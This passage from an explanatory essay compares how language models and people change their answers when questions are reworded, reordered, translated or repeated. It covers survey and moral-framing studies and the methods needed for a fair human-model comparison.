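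Consistency was less reassuring on the 36 hardest questions. In 61 cases a model took a consistent route on one of these, and its usual answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. That figure makes consistency look worse than it was, because about 30% of the 52 answers were correct but in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Under a more forgiving score, the models did at least as well on hard questions when they were consistent as when they weren't. Mehta had also defined hard questions as those the models usually got wrong, so a high error rate was partly built in. Even so, a model was consistent but wrong in about 36 of the 61 cases.

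Mehta also found that asking a question three times and taking the most common answer improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because voting can't correct a mistake that an agent makes every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the four models, and 61% of its errors were mistakes it repeated every time. A user who trusted its answers because they were consistent would have no warning of these errors.

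Mehta's questions all had known answers. Some researchers are interested in consistency because contested questions have none. We can't mark a model's answer on whether insects are conscious, but we can agree that it should give the same answer when the question is reworded. Caspar Oesterheld wanted to know whether training a model for this kind of consistency might also make it better at philosophy. In a small preliminary experiment, which a colleague shared on the discussion forum LessWrong, he had models rate critiques on philosophical and similar subjects, then compared how well they ranked the critiques with how much their ratings changed across 398 rewordings.

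The more consistent models were somewhat better at the task, with a correlation of 0.38 across 32 models, or 0.19 when Oesterheld included an outlier. More capable models might be better at both, so varying the instructions given to a single model is more informative. Across 116 random combinations of prompt and randomness setting for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24, which means that differences in consistency accounted for about 6% of the differences in skill. For an older model, Haiku 3, it was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Oesterheld also had to adjust his measure of consistency, because a model that gave every critique nearly the same rating would otherwise have scored as highly consistent. These results suggest that consistency is a weak sign of philosophical skill, and they don't show that training for one would improve the other.

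Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should try to remove framing effects and similar biases. Their paper is a commentary with no new data. They argue that many human biases are shortcuts that work well in ordinary circumstances, and that a doctor may have good reason to tell a patient about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. They also argue that removing a bias is not neutral, because someone has to choose what replaces it.

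For example, suppose a model given the 1981 disease problem chooses the safe programme when it reads "saved" and the gamble when it reads "die". A developer could make it consistent by training it to choose either the safe programme or the gamble under both wordings, and consistency doesn't favour either. Two developers could therefore produce equally consistent models that give opposite advice, and users might take each of them to be objective. This is a good reason for developers to be open about which way they corrected a bias. It is a weaker reason to leave the bias alone, because whoever words the question would then determine the answer.

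### Changes with no reason behind them

Someone who values consistency can accept most of these arguments and still object when an answer changes because of the wording. The author who apologises for errors in her book has grounds for the apology and for each of her claims. The doctor who feels the pull of both mercy and duty has a reason on each side. A person who switches programmes because "saved" has become "die" has no such reason. Queloz himself quotes Bernard Williams's remark that beliefs which changed too often for internal reasons would be more like "propositional moods". Even Kolodny could treat a change caused by wording as a warning. The reasons are the same under both wordings, so unless they permit either answer, at least one answer goes against them.

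Unstable preferences can also cost money. Suppose a model keeps a client's savings in one of three funds, A, B, or C. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and the savings start in A.

1. The model pays $10 to exchange A for B.
2. It pays $10 to exchange B for C.
3. It pays $10 to exchange C for A.

The client now owns the same fund as before and has $30 less, and the model would make the same exchanges again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if each preference is strong enough to be worth $10 and the model doesn't foresee the overall loss. Cyclic preferences were also rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. But a framing effect makes a simpler pump possible with two funds. If the model prefers A when a broker describes the funds by their chance of gains, and B when he describes them by their chance of losses, the broker can keep switching descriptions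 and charge for each exchange.

Kolodny could answer that the client's reason to object is the lost $30, and that the incoherence matters only because it led to the loss. The pump also doesn't show which preference to give up. A model that consistently chose the worst fund might lose far more. These answers seem right, but the client would still want a model without the cycle.

Options that are on a par create a related problem. Someone might reasonably give up a job in philosophy for one in consulting, and later give that up for a philosophy job just like the first but with a slightly lower salary. Neither move goes against her preferences, yet she ends up worse off than when she started. She can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. To do that, she has to remember her earlier options, but she doesn't have to rank philosophy against consulting.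 A model that begins each conversation without a record of the last one can't follow that rule from one conversation to the next.

Questions like euthanasia usually involve nothing to trade, but people can still exploit an adviser whose answer depends on the wording. A man who wants doctors to withdraw his father's treatment could rephrase the question until a chatbot agreed with him, then show his family only that reply. A chatbot that gave a balanced answer to every version would prevent this, but one that always favoured withdrawing treatment would give him the reply he wanted the first time he asked.

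## How wording, order and time change people's answers

To compare a model's inconsistency with people's, we need to know how inconsistent people are. The disease problem is the usual example, but it involves an unusual choice and produced an unusually large effect. Political surveys offer broader evidence, because researchers have spent decades asking large samples of people ordinary policy questions with varied wording.

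The General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults, reads out a list of problems and asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Smith (2006) describes how the survey began experimenting with this list in 1984, when it gave three versions to random thirds of the sample. One version mentions "welfare" and another "assistance to the poor". AP-NORC (2020) reports that 62% of Americans thought the country spent too little on assistance to the poor and 12% thought it spent too much. When interviewers asked about "welfare" in 2014, only 19% said too little and 49% said too much. (The 2014 survey interviewed about 2,500 people and gave each wording to roughly half of them.)

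We can't treat the whole gap of 43 percentage points as inconsistency in Americans' views on poverty, because the two phrases don't mean quite the same thing. "Welfare" suggests particular government programmes, which many people associate with waste and undeserving recipients, while "assistance to the poor" could include job training or free school meals. Someone could consistently want to spend less on the first and more on the second, and many people who saw both questions would probably defend giving different answers.

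"Forbid" and "not allow" are harder to tell apart. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 75% of Americans would "not allow" speeches against democracy but only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. If the groups given each wording were alike, at least 21% of people would have refused both to forbid the speeches and to allow them, although a government has to do one or the other. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser experimented with the same two words in the 1970s.

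Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the difference arises when people work out what they think or when they choose an answer to express it. A later paper, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, attributes it to the choice of answer. On this account, people with similar attitudes may answer "yes" or "no" differently depending on whether the question uses "forbid" or "allow". For instance, someone who mildly dislikes such speeches might find "yes, forbid them" too harsh and "yes, allow them" too welcoming, and so say no to both without changing her opinion.

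### Questions of fact

Wording also affects answers about facts. In "'Global Warming' or 'Climate Change'?", Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether the world's climate had been changing. Among Republicans, 44% said that "global warming" was real and 60% said that "climate change" was. Democrats gave nearly the same answer either way (87% and 86%). The measured partisan gap was 43 points with "global warming" and 26 with "climate change".

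Again, the questions were not exact paraphrases. The first referred to temperatures possibly "going up" and the second to temperatures possibly "changing". A person who thinks the climate has always fluctuated could accept the second and reject the first. That may explain some of the Republicans' answers, though probably few of them had the distinction in mind before the interview.

The form of a question can change people's answers even when its content stays the same. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. When researchers ask whether a false rumour is true, this bias makes belief in the rumour look more common than it is. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* identifies 28 studies that asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement, 27 of which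 used a format prone to this bias, such as "agree or disagree" or "true or false".

People may also give an answer they don't believe in order to support their party. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this in "Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics" (2015). They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers made one party look good, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. In a national survey, the gap between the parties' answers was about 55% smaller among participants who were told that each correct answer would improve their chance of winning a $200 gift certificate. In a second experiment, with people recruited online, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60%, and by about 80% when the researchers also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know".

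The effect of paying for "don't know" is the most informative part, because it suggests that many people had no firm belief about the fact and guessed in their party's favour when nothing was at stake. If so, their usual answers were neither lies nor sincere beliefs. But payment might also lead people to give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. Someone who thinks the government invents its unemployment figures could still report the official figure to win the prize. The results also may not extend to more extreme claims. Adam Berinsky found in 2018 that few people who endorsed political rumours, such as that Barack Obama was a Muslim, seemed to do so just to express their dislike.

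### Three explanations of unstable answers

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about why people's answers are unstable, and their three main explanations imply very different things about whether people have opinions at all.

In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), Philip Converse used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse thought that many respondents had no real attitude and were in effect answering at random.

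Converse's main evidence was the timing of the changes. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers matched about as well four years apart as two years apart. If their opinions had been drifting, the answers four years apart should have matched less well. Converse inferred that fewer than 20% of the sample had a real, stable opinion on the question and that the rest were guessing each time.

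Christopher Achen showed in 1975 that the same pattern has a kinder explanation. Suppose everyone has a real opinion, but vague questions and crude answer scales add random error to each answer. Let ρ be the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects their real opinions, and let s be the correlation between their real opinions in one interview and in the next. If opinions change at a steady rate, then the correlation between answers is

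- ρs for two successive interviews, and
- ρs² for the first interview and the third.

If both correlations are 0.4, then s must be 1 and ρ must be 0.4, which means that real opinions have not changed and 60% of the variation in the answers is error. When Achen applied this kind of correction to Converse's data, people's underlying opinions looked highly stable.

The calculation can't show whether the error comes from bad questions or from respondents without opinions, since both add noise. Achen therefore checked who gave the noisiest answers. If the noise came from people without opinions, it should have been much greater among those with little education or interest in politics. He found that such characteristics predicted very little of it, and concluded that it came mostly from the questions.

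In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen with a simpler method. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, since random errors tend to cancel out in an average. For example, if answers to any two questions on a subject correlate at 0.4, the average of ten such answers should correlate with the average of another ten at about 0.87. The researchers found that averaging more answers made people's measured positions steadily more stable. These positions could approach the stability of party identification, one of the most stable things political surveys measure.

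But a person's average answer can be stable even if she has no settled view on any one of the questions. Someone whose answers on taxes, pensions and housing all waver may still reliably lean left on economic policy. The stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found in models also came from averaging many choices, so they could be stable even if the individual choices wavered. An average across forty moral questions doesn't show whether someone has an opinion about euthanasia.

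More recent evidence has revived Converse's explanation. Sean Freeder, Gabriel Lenz and Shad Turney (2019) found that people in the United States and Britain mostly held stable views when they knew which positions go together ideologically and agreed with their party. They estimated that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. People who had this knowledge gave stable answers to the same questions, which is evidence against the idea that bad questions cause most of the instability. People also give opinions on things they cannot have thought about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered an opinion.

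The third explanation is that people construct their answers when someone asks. Zaller and Feldman argued in "A Simple Theory of the Survey Response" (1992) that most people have many considerations about an issue, some of which conflict. A woman may remember both her neighbour's struggle to pay the rent and a news story about benefit fraud. When an interviewer asks about government spending, she answers from whichever considerations come to mind first, and these depend on the wording, the previous question and what happened to her that morning. Zaller and Feldman tested this by asking people what they had thought about while answering. Many had thought of points on both sides, and their answers were less stable over time.

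Wording experiments favour this explanation because changing "welfare" to "the poor" moves a large part of the population's answers in the same direction. We should expect this if "welfare" reminds people of fraud and "the poor" reminds them of their neighbours. If people with no opinions guessed, as many of them should choose "too little" for one wording as for the other. Random error should push answers in both directions, so it doesn't predict the shift either.

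The three explanations can each be right about different people. The Cincinnati residents cannot have had an attitude to an imaginary law before the interview. Holleman's work suggests that someone who would neither forbid nor allow a speech may well have a single attitude that the questions record badly. Answers about welfare fit Zaller and Feldman's explanation best. So "people are inconsistent too" is a vague defence of models unless we say which kind of human inconsistency theirs resembles. A model that chooses whichever option is labelled "(B)" is more like someone guessing about an imaginary law than someone torn between two memories. A model whose answer depends on whose account of a quarrel it has read could be closer to what Zaller and Feldman describe.

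### Framing and order in moral judgement

Moral judgements also change with the wording, even though people often care more about moral questions than about the regulation of electric power. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral choice positively in one version, for example by lives saved, and negatively in another, for example by lives lost.

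They measured the effect with a statistic called d, the difference between the average answers to the two versions divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If people rate an action on a seven-point scale and the standard deviation is two points, d = 0.5 means that the wording moves the average by one point. For a yes-or-no question, d = 0.5 is roughly a change from 60% answering yes to 40%.

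When different people saw each version, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). It was slightly larger for the exact disease problem (0.55) than for everything else (0.46). There was no statistically significant drop outside questions of life and death, and students and other adults responded about equally. The 1981 result, the most famous example of framing, has a d of about 1.2 by a common conversion, more than twice the average.

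Even that average is probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and McDonald and colleagues found signs of this. Small studies with weak results were scarce, and a suspicious number of results fell at the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for the missing studies, they added 93 imaginary ones to make the spread of results symmetrical. The estimate then fell to d = 0.22, which for a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between a 55–45 split and a 45–55 one. This method is fairly crude, since results can be lopsided for other reasons, such as small studies using stronger wordings. The true average may lie between the two figures.

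The number of people who change their minds is harder to measure. In an earlier review, Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded that framing leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged, based on the difference between groups who saw different wordings. McDonald and colleagues object that this difference does not measure how many individuals the wording affects. Suppose that 40% of people approve of an action under one wording and 60% under another. Perhaps 20% of people switched to approval and nobody else changed their answer. But the groups' percentages would be the same if 30% switched to approval and 10% switched away from it, and then the wording would have changed twice as many answers.

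Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tried to solve this problem by giving each participant every version of a question. They tested four types of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthened the case against relying on some, though not all, of our moral judgements. A person who sees both versions may notice the similarity and make her answers match, so such a study could miss some of the framing effects that occur in ordinary life.

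### Whether expertise and reflection help

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less prone to framing effects than other academics, which is some evidence that these effects don't come from ignorance or haste. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among philosophers, 79% of those who saw the "die" wording first chose the gamble, against 32% of those who saw "saved" first. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

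Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took longer than the other participants, typically 77 seconds instead of 45 on the first of these problems, but the wording affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue beforehand.

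The same people also judged trolley problems, rating each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting a runaway boxcar got an average rating of 3.2, on the "good" side of the scale, when that case came first. When it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path, the average was 4.2, on the "bad" side. The order affected philosophers no less than other academics, and again the instruction to reflect did not reduce the effect.

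This order effect is less foolish than it looks, because wanting to give consistent answers can itself make them depend on the order of the questions. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills one person to save five, and so judge diverting more harshly. The share who rated the two actions exactly the same was 24% when diverting came first and 45% when it came second. But if the similarity between the cases matters morally, it should matter in either order, and people who judged diverting first did not usually apply the same reasoning to pushing.

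This study counts against the popular view that people waver only because they haven't thought about the question. Many of these philosophers had thought about trolley problems for years, and 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them. But the study doesn't show that reflection never helps, because half a minute of extra thought alone at a computer is very different from a week of argument with colleagues.

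### Answering in a foreign language

The language of a question can also change how bilingual people answer it. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014), in "Your Morals Depend on Language", asked 725 people about the trolley problem in either their native language or one they had learned later. The participants were native Spanish speakers who knew English and native English speakers who knew Spanish. In their native language, 18% said they would push a man off a bridge to save five people, compared with 44% in a foreign language. The share who would divert the trolley hardly differed (81% and 80%).

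Costa and colleagues suggest that using a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to pushing the man, so the number of lives at stake influences them more. The result can't be due to Spanish words for pushing sounding milder than English ones, because the researchers tested speakers of both languages. Another possibility is that some people missed details in the language they knew less well, but confusion alone should also have affected their answers about diverting the trolley.

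Li and colleagues guessed that a multilingual person, unlike GPT-4, would be consistent across languages. The trolley study suggests that she might not be on at least one moral question, though each participant answered in only one language, so we know this about groups and not about individuals. GPT-4's answers also changed in a different way. It tended to favour the country whose language the question was in, whereas the Spanish and English speakers were more willing to push the man when asked in their foreign language. We still don't know whether people who speak both Russian and Ukrainian would change their answer about Crimea.

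### The same dilemma a week later

People can answer the same question differently when asked again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about whether someone should cause one death to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

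The average correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 means the first ratings predicted the second perfectly and 0 means they did not predict them at all. About 49% of the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points. Many of those changes were only of degree, like the shifts from "yes" to "probably yes" in the study of cancer patients by Wolfe and colleagues. But 14% of the ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half of the participants (54%) changed sides on at least one of the six dilemmas.

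The dilemmas are artificial, so the researchers compared their result with retests of other measures of moral judgement. An earlier study of similar dilemmas also found a correlation of 0.66. For a questionnaire about general moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.82 across two studies. These correlations are broadly similar, so people's answers to trolley-like dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable.

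Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that many of these changes came from people changing their minds for good reasons. Changes of that kind would not be a concern. In a third session, which 241 participants completed properly, about 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about at least one. Those among them whose ratings had in fact moved accounted for only about 19% of the switches from one side to the other. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to change.

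The researchers also argue that a reasoned change should last. They found that people who had switched sides between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching again between the second and third, compared with people who hadn't. This is weaker evidence against reasoned change than it seems. Only about 12% of ratings switched sides between the second and third sessions, so roughly a third of the earlier switches would have been followed by another. The other two-thirds would have lasted at least another week. Some of these people may have changed their minds for reasons they didn't remember or report, and others may have had no settled view and happened to choose the same side twice.

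Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also say that some of the instability could be measurement error. People may take imaginary dilemmas less seriously than real ones, and may find it hard to express the same opinion twice on a seven-point scale. This is Achen's explanation applied to morality, and it explains a move from 5 to 6 better than a move from 2 to 6. When people changed sides, they moved 3.6 points on average.

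### Close calls

Asking people to choose between two patients avoids the problem of the seven-point scale. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up in every session. To make the repeated pairs harder to recognise, the researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the details.

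In the larger of their two studies, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years and the second only 5, and the first also had two elderly dependants while the second had none, and had waited longer. People picked the patient they usually chose at least 99% of the time in these three pairs. In the other three, each patient had some advantages, and participants disagreed about who should get the kidney. They picked the patient they usually chose between 86% and 88% of the time in those pairs.

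These figures make people look steadier than a simple retest would. Someone who chooses the same patient 86% of the time can still give conflicting answers on two occasions picked at random. Allowing for how much participants varied, two answers from the same person would conflict about one time in five in the mixed cases. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

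The instability doesn't seem to come from carelessness. In the mixed cases, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they kept to it, in one case 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, and so how close they would find each pair. People changed their answers most often when their own priorities made the two patients nearly equal. Mazeika and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o. Its choice between money and a car depended on the order of the options only when the two were close in value to the model.

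*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found much the same with more people. It analysed 404 participants who each completed three to five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, these 404 were the ones who kept coming back and passed the attention checks, so the figures may understate how often a less diligent group would change their answers.

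Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how each person made decisions. Some people seemed to simplify over time and consider fewer details about the patients, while others varied without any clear pattern. An AI system trained on people's choices should presumably follow a change when someone has reconsidered and adopted a new principle, but not when they were just tired. The choices alone often can't show which happened.

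### What stays the same

Many answers do stay the same. Even in the retest of moral dilemmas, about half of the ratings were identical a week later, and three-quarters stayed on the same side of the scale or at its midpoint. In the Transplant dilemma, whose classic version has a surgeon kill a healthy person to give his organs to five others, 70% of people gave exactly the same rating and only 8% changed sides. Answers to the obvious kidney cases were even more stable.

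A change of wording can affect only some people or some questions. Democrats were equally likely to accept "global warming" and "climate change", and using a foreign language changed answers to the bridge dilemma but not the switch dilemma. An average effect can hide these differences, because a small average shift may combine a large shift among undecided people with no shift among the rest.

A question can divide people even when each person's answer is stable. In the kidney studies, people were less stable on the cases that divided them. Abortion divides Americans at least as deeply, but Converse and Gregory Markus found, in interviews with the same people between 1972 and 1976, that opinions on abortion were considerably more stable than opinions on most other policies. Many people on each side had a firm view, whereas most participants in the kidney studies had never considered how to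 allocate a kidney between two strangers with mixed advantages before the experiment. A model that wavers about abortion as much as people waver about kidneys is behaving more like someone considering the question for the first time than like a typical person with a view on abortion.

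## What a like-for-like comparison requires

Most framing experiments give each person only one wording, so they don't show how many people would change their answer. Researchers usually give a model every wording, so they can count directly how often its answer changes. To compare the two, we first need to work out how many people could change their answer, given the percentages who chose each answer under each wording.

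### How many people would switch

In the disease problem, 72% of one group chose the safe programme when it "saved" people, and 22% of another group chose it when people would "die". Suppose the groups were alike, so that the two figures show how a single group would have answered each wording. Let x be the percentage who would choose the safe programme under both. Then

- 72 − x percent would choose it only under "saved", and
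- 22 − x percent would choose it only under "die".

These are the people who switch, and together they make up 94 − 2x percent of the group.

Only 22% chose the safe programme under "die", so x, the percentage who would choose it under both wordings, can't be more than 22. If x is 22, 50% of the group switch, all of them from the safe programme to the gamble. If x is 0, 94% switch, with 72% moving to the gamble and 22% moving to the safe programme. The other 6% gamble both times. The published result therefore fits any share of people switching from 50% to 94%.

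The low end seems more plausible, because it is hard to see why the word "die" would attract many people to the safe programme. But the percentages can't confirm this, which is why Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave each participant every version of a question. The range is even wider for small effects. McDonald and colleagues found a corrected average for moral framing of roughly 55% approval against 45%, which would fit anywhere from 10% to 100% of people switching.

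### What happens when nobody changes the wording

Suppose a model chooses the safe programme with probability 0.72 when the question says "saved" and 0.22 when it says "die". If we ask each version of the question once, in separate conversations, the two answers will differ with probability (0.72 × 0.78) + (0.28 × 0.22) = 0.62, a switching rate well within the human range.

The model would often change its answer even with the same wording. If we ask the "saved" version twice, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.40. For the "die" version, the probability is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.34. A switching rate is hard to interpret without this repeat baseline, which averages 37% here. The change in wording adds 25 percentage points, bringing the switching rate to 62%.

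In general, if a model picks an option with probability p under one wording and q under the other, its switching rate exceeds the average repeat rate by exactly (p − q)², which here is 0.5², or 0.25. A model that chose at random under both wordings would switch half the time, even though the wording had no effect. In people, the lowest switching rate the 1981 result allows is 50%, which would mean the wording had changed half the group's choices.

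The result also depends on a software setting that turns random draws on or off. With the draws off, our model always chooses the safe programme under "saved" and always gambles under "die". Its switching rate rises from 62% to 100% and its repeat rate falls to zero, although its probabilities have not changed. If its probability of choosing the safe programme under "die" had been 0.55, it would have chosen that programme under both wordings, and the setting would have hidden the effect of the wording completely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures how often models' answers change under paraphrase with the randomness removed. It therefore describes such results as complementary to those from repeated sampling, not directly comparable with them.

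Some studies do measure the baseline, meaning how often a model disagrees with itself when the question stays the same. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva had four models judge 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit three times each before changing them. The models disagreed with themselves in 4–13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, so most of those changes may have been noise. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, which noise alone can't explain. The researchers set the models' randomness fairly low, and a higher setting would probably raise the baseline.

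A baseline can also change how we interpret a figure that looks like an effect of paraphrasing. The researchers behind *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 42 models 30 open-ended prompts and four paraphrases of each. On a scale where identical replies would score 1, the average similarity between replies to a prompt and replies to its paraphrases was 0.781. Replies to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.821, so about four-fifths of the shortfall was there without any paraphrasing. (Similar text is not the same as an identical opinion, so this tells us little about contested questions.)

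The human side of the comparison also needs a baseline for how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. In the kidney experiments, two answers from the same person to the same mixed case conflicted about one time in five. If people are that inconsistent on the disease problem, some of those who give different answers to the two wordings would have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same.

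### One person or a crowd

The model's repeat rate of 40% is also roughly the chance that two students picked at random from the "saved" group gave different answers. So, as in the example of the hundred security experts and the single expert, the model's answers vary about as much as the group's but may vary much more than any one student's would.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, illustrate the difference between disagreement among people and uncertainty within one person with The Dress, a photograph of a dress whose colours people saw in two different ways. Averaging everyone's answers would make people appear very unsure about the colours, but each person was adamant. The researchers recommend comparing models trained on many people's text with the whole spread of human answers, but say a model told to answer as a particular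 person should be as consistent as that person. On their view, a model should reproduce a population's disagreements by simulating many people who are each fairly consistent, rather than by contradicting itself.

Researchers often treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from a crowd. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) had 19 to 24 human ratings of each item, so it prompted each model repeatedly to get the same number. This is a reasonable way to compare average ratings, or to see whether a model's ratings spread out like the public's, but it can't show whether the model is as consistent as a single person.

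A model that gives advice should be compared with a single adviser. Comparing it with a group would favour the model, because the human figure would then include disagreement between advisers as well as each adviser's own inconsistency.

### When consistent people form an inconsistent majority

A crowd can also contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three people vote on two claims about euthanasia. P is that dying patients have a right to a doctor's help to end their lives, and Q is that safeguards can protect patients from pressure. They also vote on whether both claims are true.

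| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each person is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and denies that both are true. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) traces the theory that grew out of this dilemma to a paradox that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described. Philip Pettit developed the dilemma, and he and Christian List turned it into a theorem about the limits of combining judgements.

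In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) suggest that some of a model's inconsistency comes from learning from many authors. The model may become confident in each statement roughly in proportion to how many authors assert it, so it could contradict itself even if every author was consistent.

In our example, such a model would give "yes" a probability of two-thirds for P, two-thirds for Q and one-third for "P and Q". If it always gave its most likely answer, it would contradict itself every time. If it chose each answer at random, independently of the others, using these probabilities, its three answers would conflict about 48% of the time. But if it picked one of the three people at random and answered every question as that person, it would never contradict itself. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, so how often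 the model contradicts itself depends on how it turns them into answers.

Betz and Richardson tested their hypothesis on simulated authors, so they knew what each one believed. They created 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height, and wrote texts in a tiny invented language whose only statements were that one player was taller or shorter than another. The researchers trained a new model on each group's texts and measured its confidence in statements about pairs of players.

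When most of the authors had a view on a statement and could express it, the model's confidence was typically within about 0.10 to 0.15 of the share who agreed with it. The models also contradicted themselves. For example, a model might hold that A is taller than B and B is taller than C, but that A is shorter than C. Some models had contradictions of this kind in as many as one in five of the cases tested. These were more common in models whose authors' combined votes contained more of them (a correlation of 0.54).

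Betz and Richardson attribute the contradictions to the voting because they see no other explanation. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, and some of that could have another explanation. Authors who disagree a lot produce texts that are harder to learn from, which could cause mistakes of many kinds. The contradictions were also not permanent. When the researchers had the models write out what followed from their own beliefs and then trained them on those texts, violations in one type of group fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%. More training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement.

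Betz and Richardson say it remains an open question whether any of this applies to models trained on ordinary language. Their 2023 follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, also used artificial texts. Their research project, DebateLab@KIT, says in an online summary, *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, that the experiments confirmed that large language models form their first judgements this way, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

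Researchers could test the hypothesis on a real model by checking whether it contradicts itself more on subjects where the people who wrote its training text disagree. One of the paper's own examples doesn't fit this pattern well. The model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw, but presumably few writers disagree about where Paris is.

The dilemma also needs at least three connected statements, since a majority can't both accept and reject the same statement. So the hypothesis might explain why a model's answers on a topic don't fit together, but not why its answer changes when someone relabels the options. If the hypothesis is right, the closest human comparison for topic consistency is a committee that votes on each question separately.

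### Memory and the number of attempts

A fair comparison also requires testing people and AI systems under similar conditions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend designing tests around what people and programs can each do, and giving both the same kinds of questions. Their focus was mostly on accuracy, but much of their advice applies to consistency.

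Memory matters more for consistency than for most abilities. A person who sees both versions of the disease problem in one sitting can match her answers, but a model that sees them in separate conversations normally can't, so that comparison favours people. If researchers put both versions to the model in one conversation but ask people a week apart, the comparison favours the model, because its earlier answer is still part of the conversation.

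One solution is to ask each person only one question. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each participant two practice items and then a single test sentence, to prevent fatigue and learning. But one answer per person brings back the problem of the 50–94% range. A better method for inconsistency is to leave a long gap between repeated questions, disguise them, as the kidney researchers did, and ask the model in separate conversations. This can't make memory exactly equal, because researchers can't erase what a participant remembers. Fatigue has the opposite effect. A long test favours models because people tire and models don't.

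People and models should also answer each question the same number of times. Suppose someone gives her usual answer 90% of the time. If we ask her twice, her answers will agree 82% of the time, but if we ask her 16 times, all 16 will agree only about 19% of the time. Oh and Demberg counted how often models gave the same answer in all 16 formats. Comparing those figures with a human study that used two wordings would make the models look much less consistent than they are.

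### Instructions and answer format

Unequal instructions favour whichever side gets more help. In the dispute over nested clauses, people got more help than the models until Lampinen gave the models worked examples. *CogGym* (2026), a project for comparing people and models on psychology experiments, avoids the problem by building each prompt from the instructions, materials and response options that the human participants saw.

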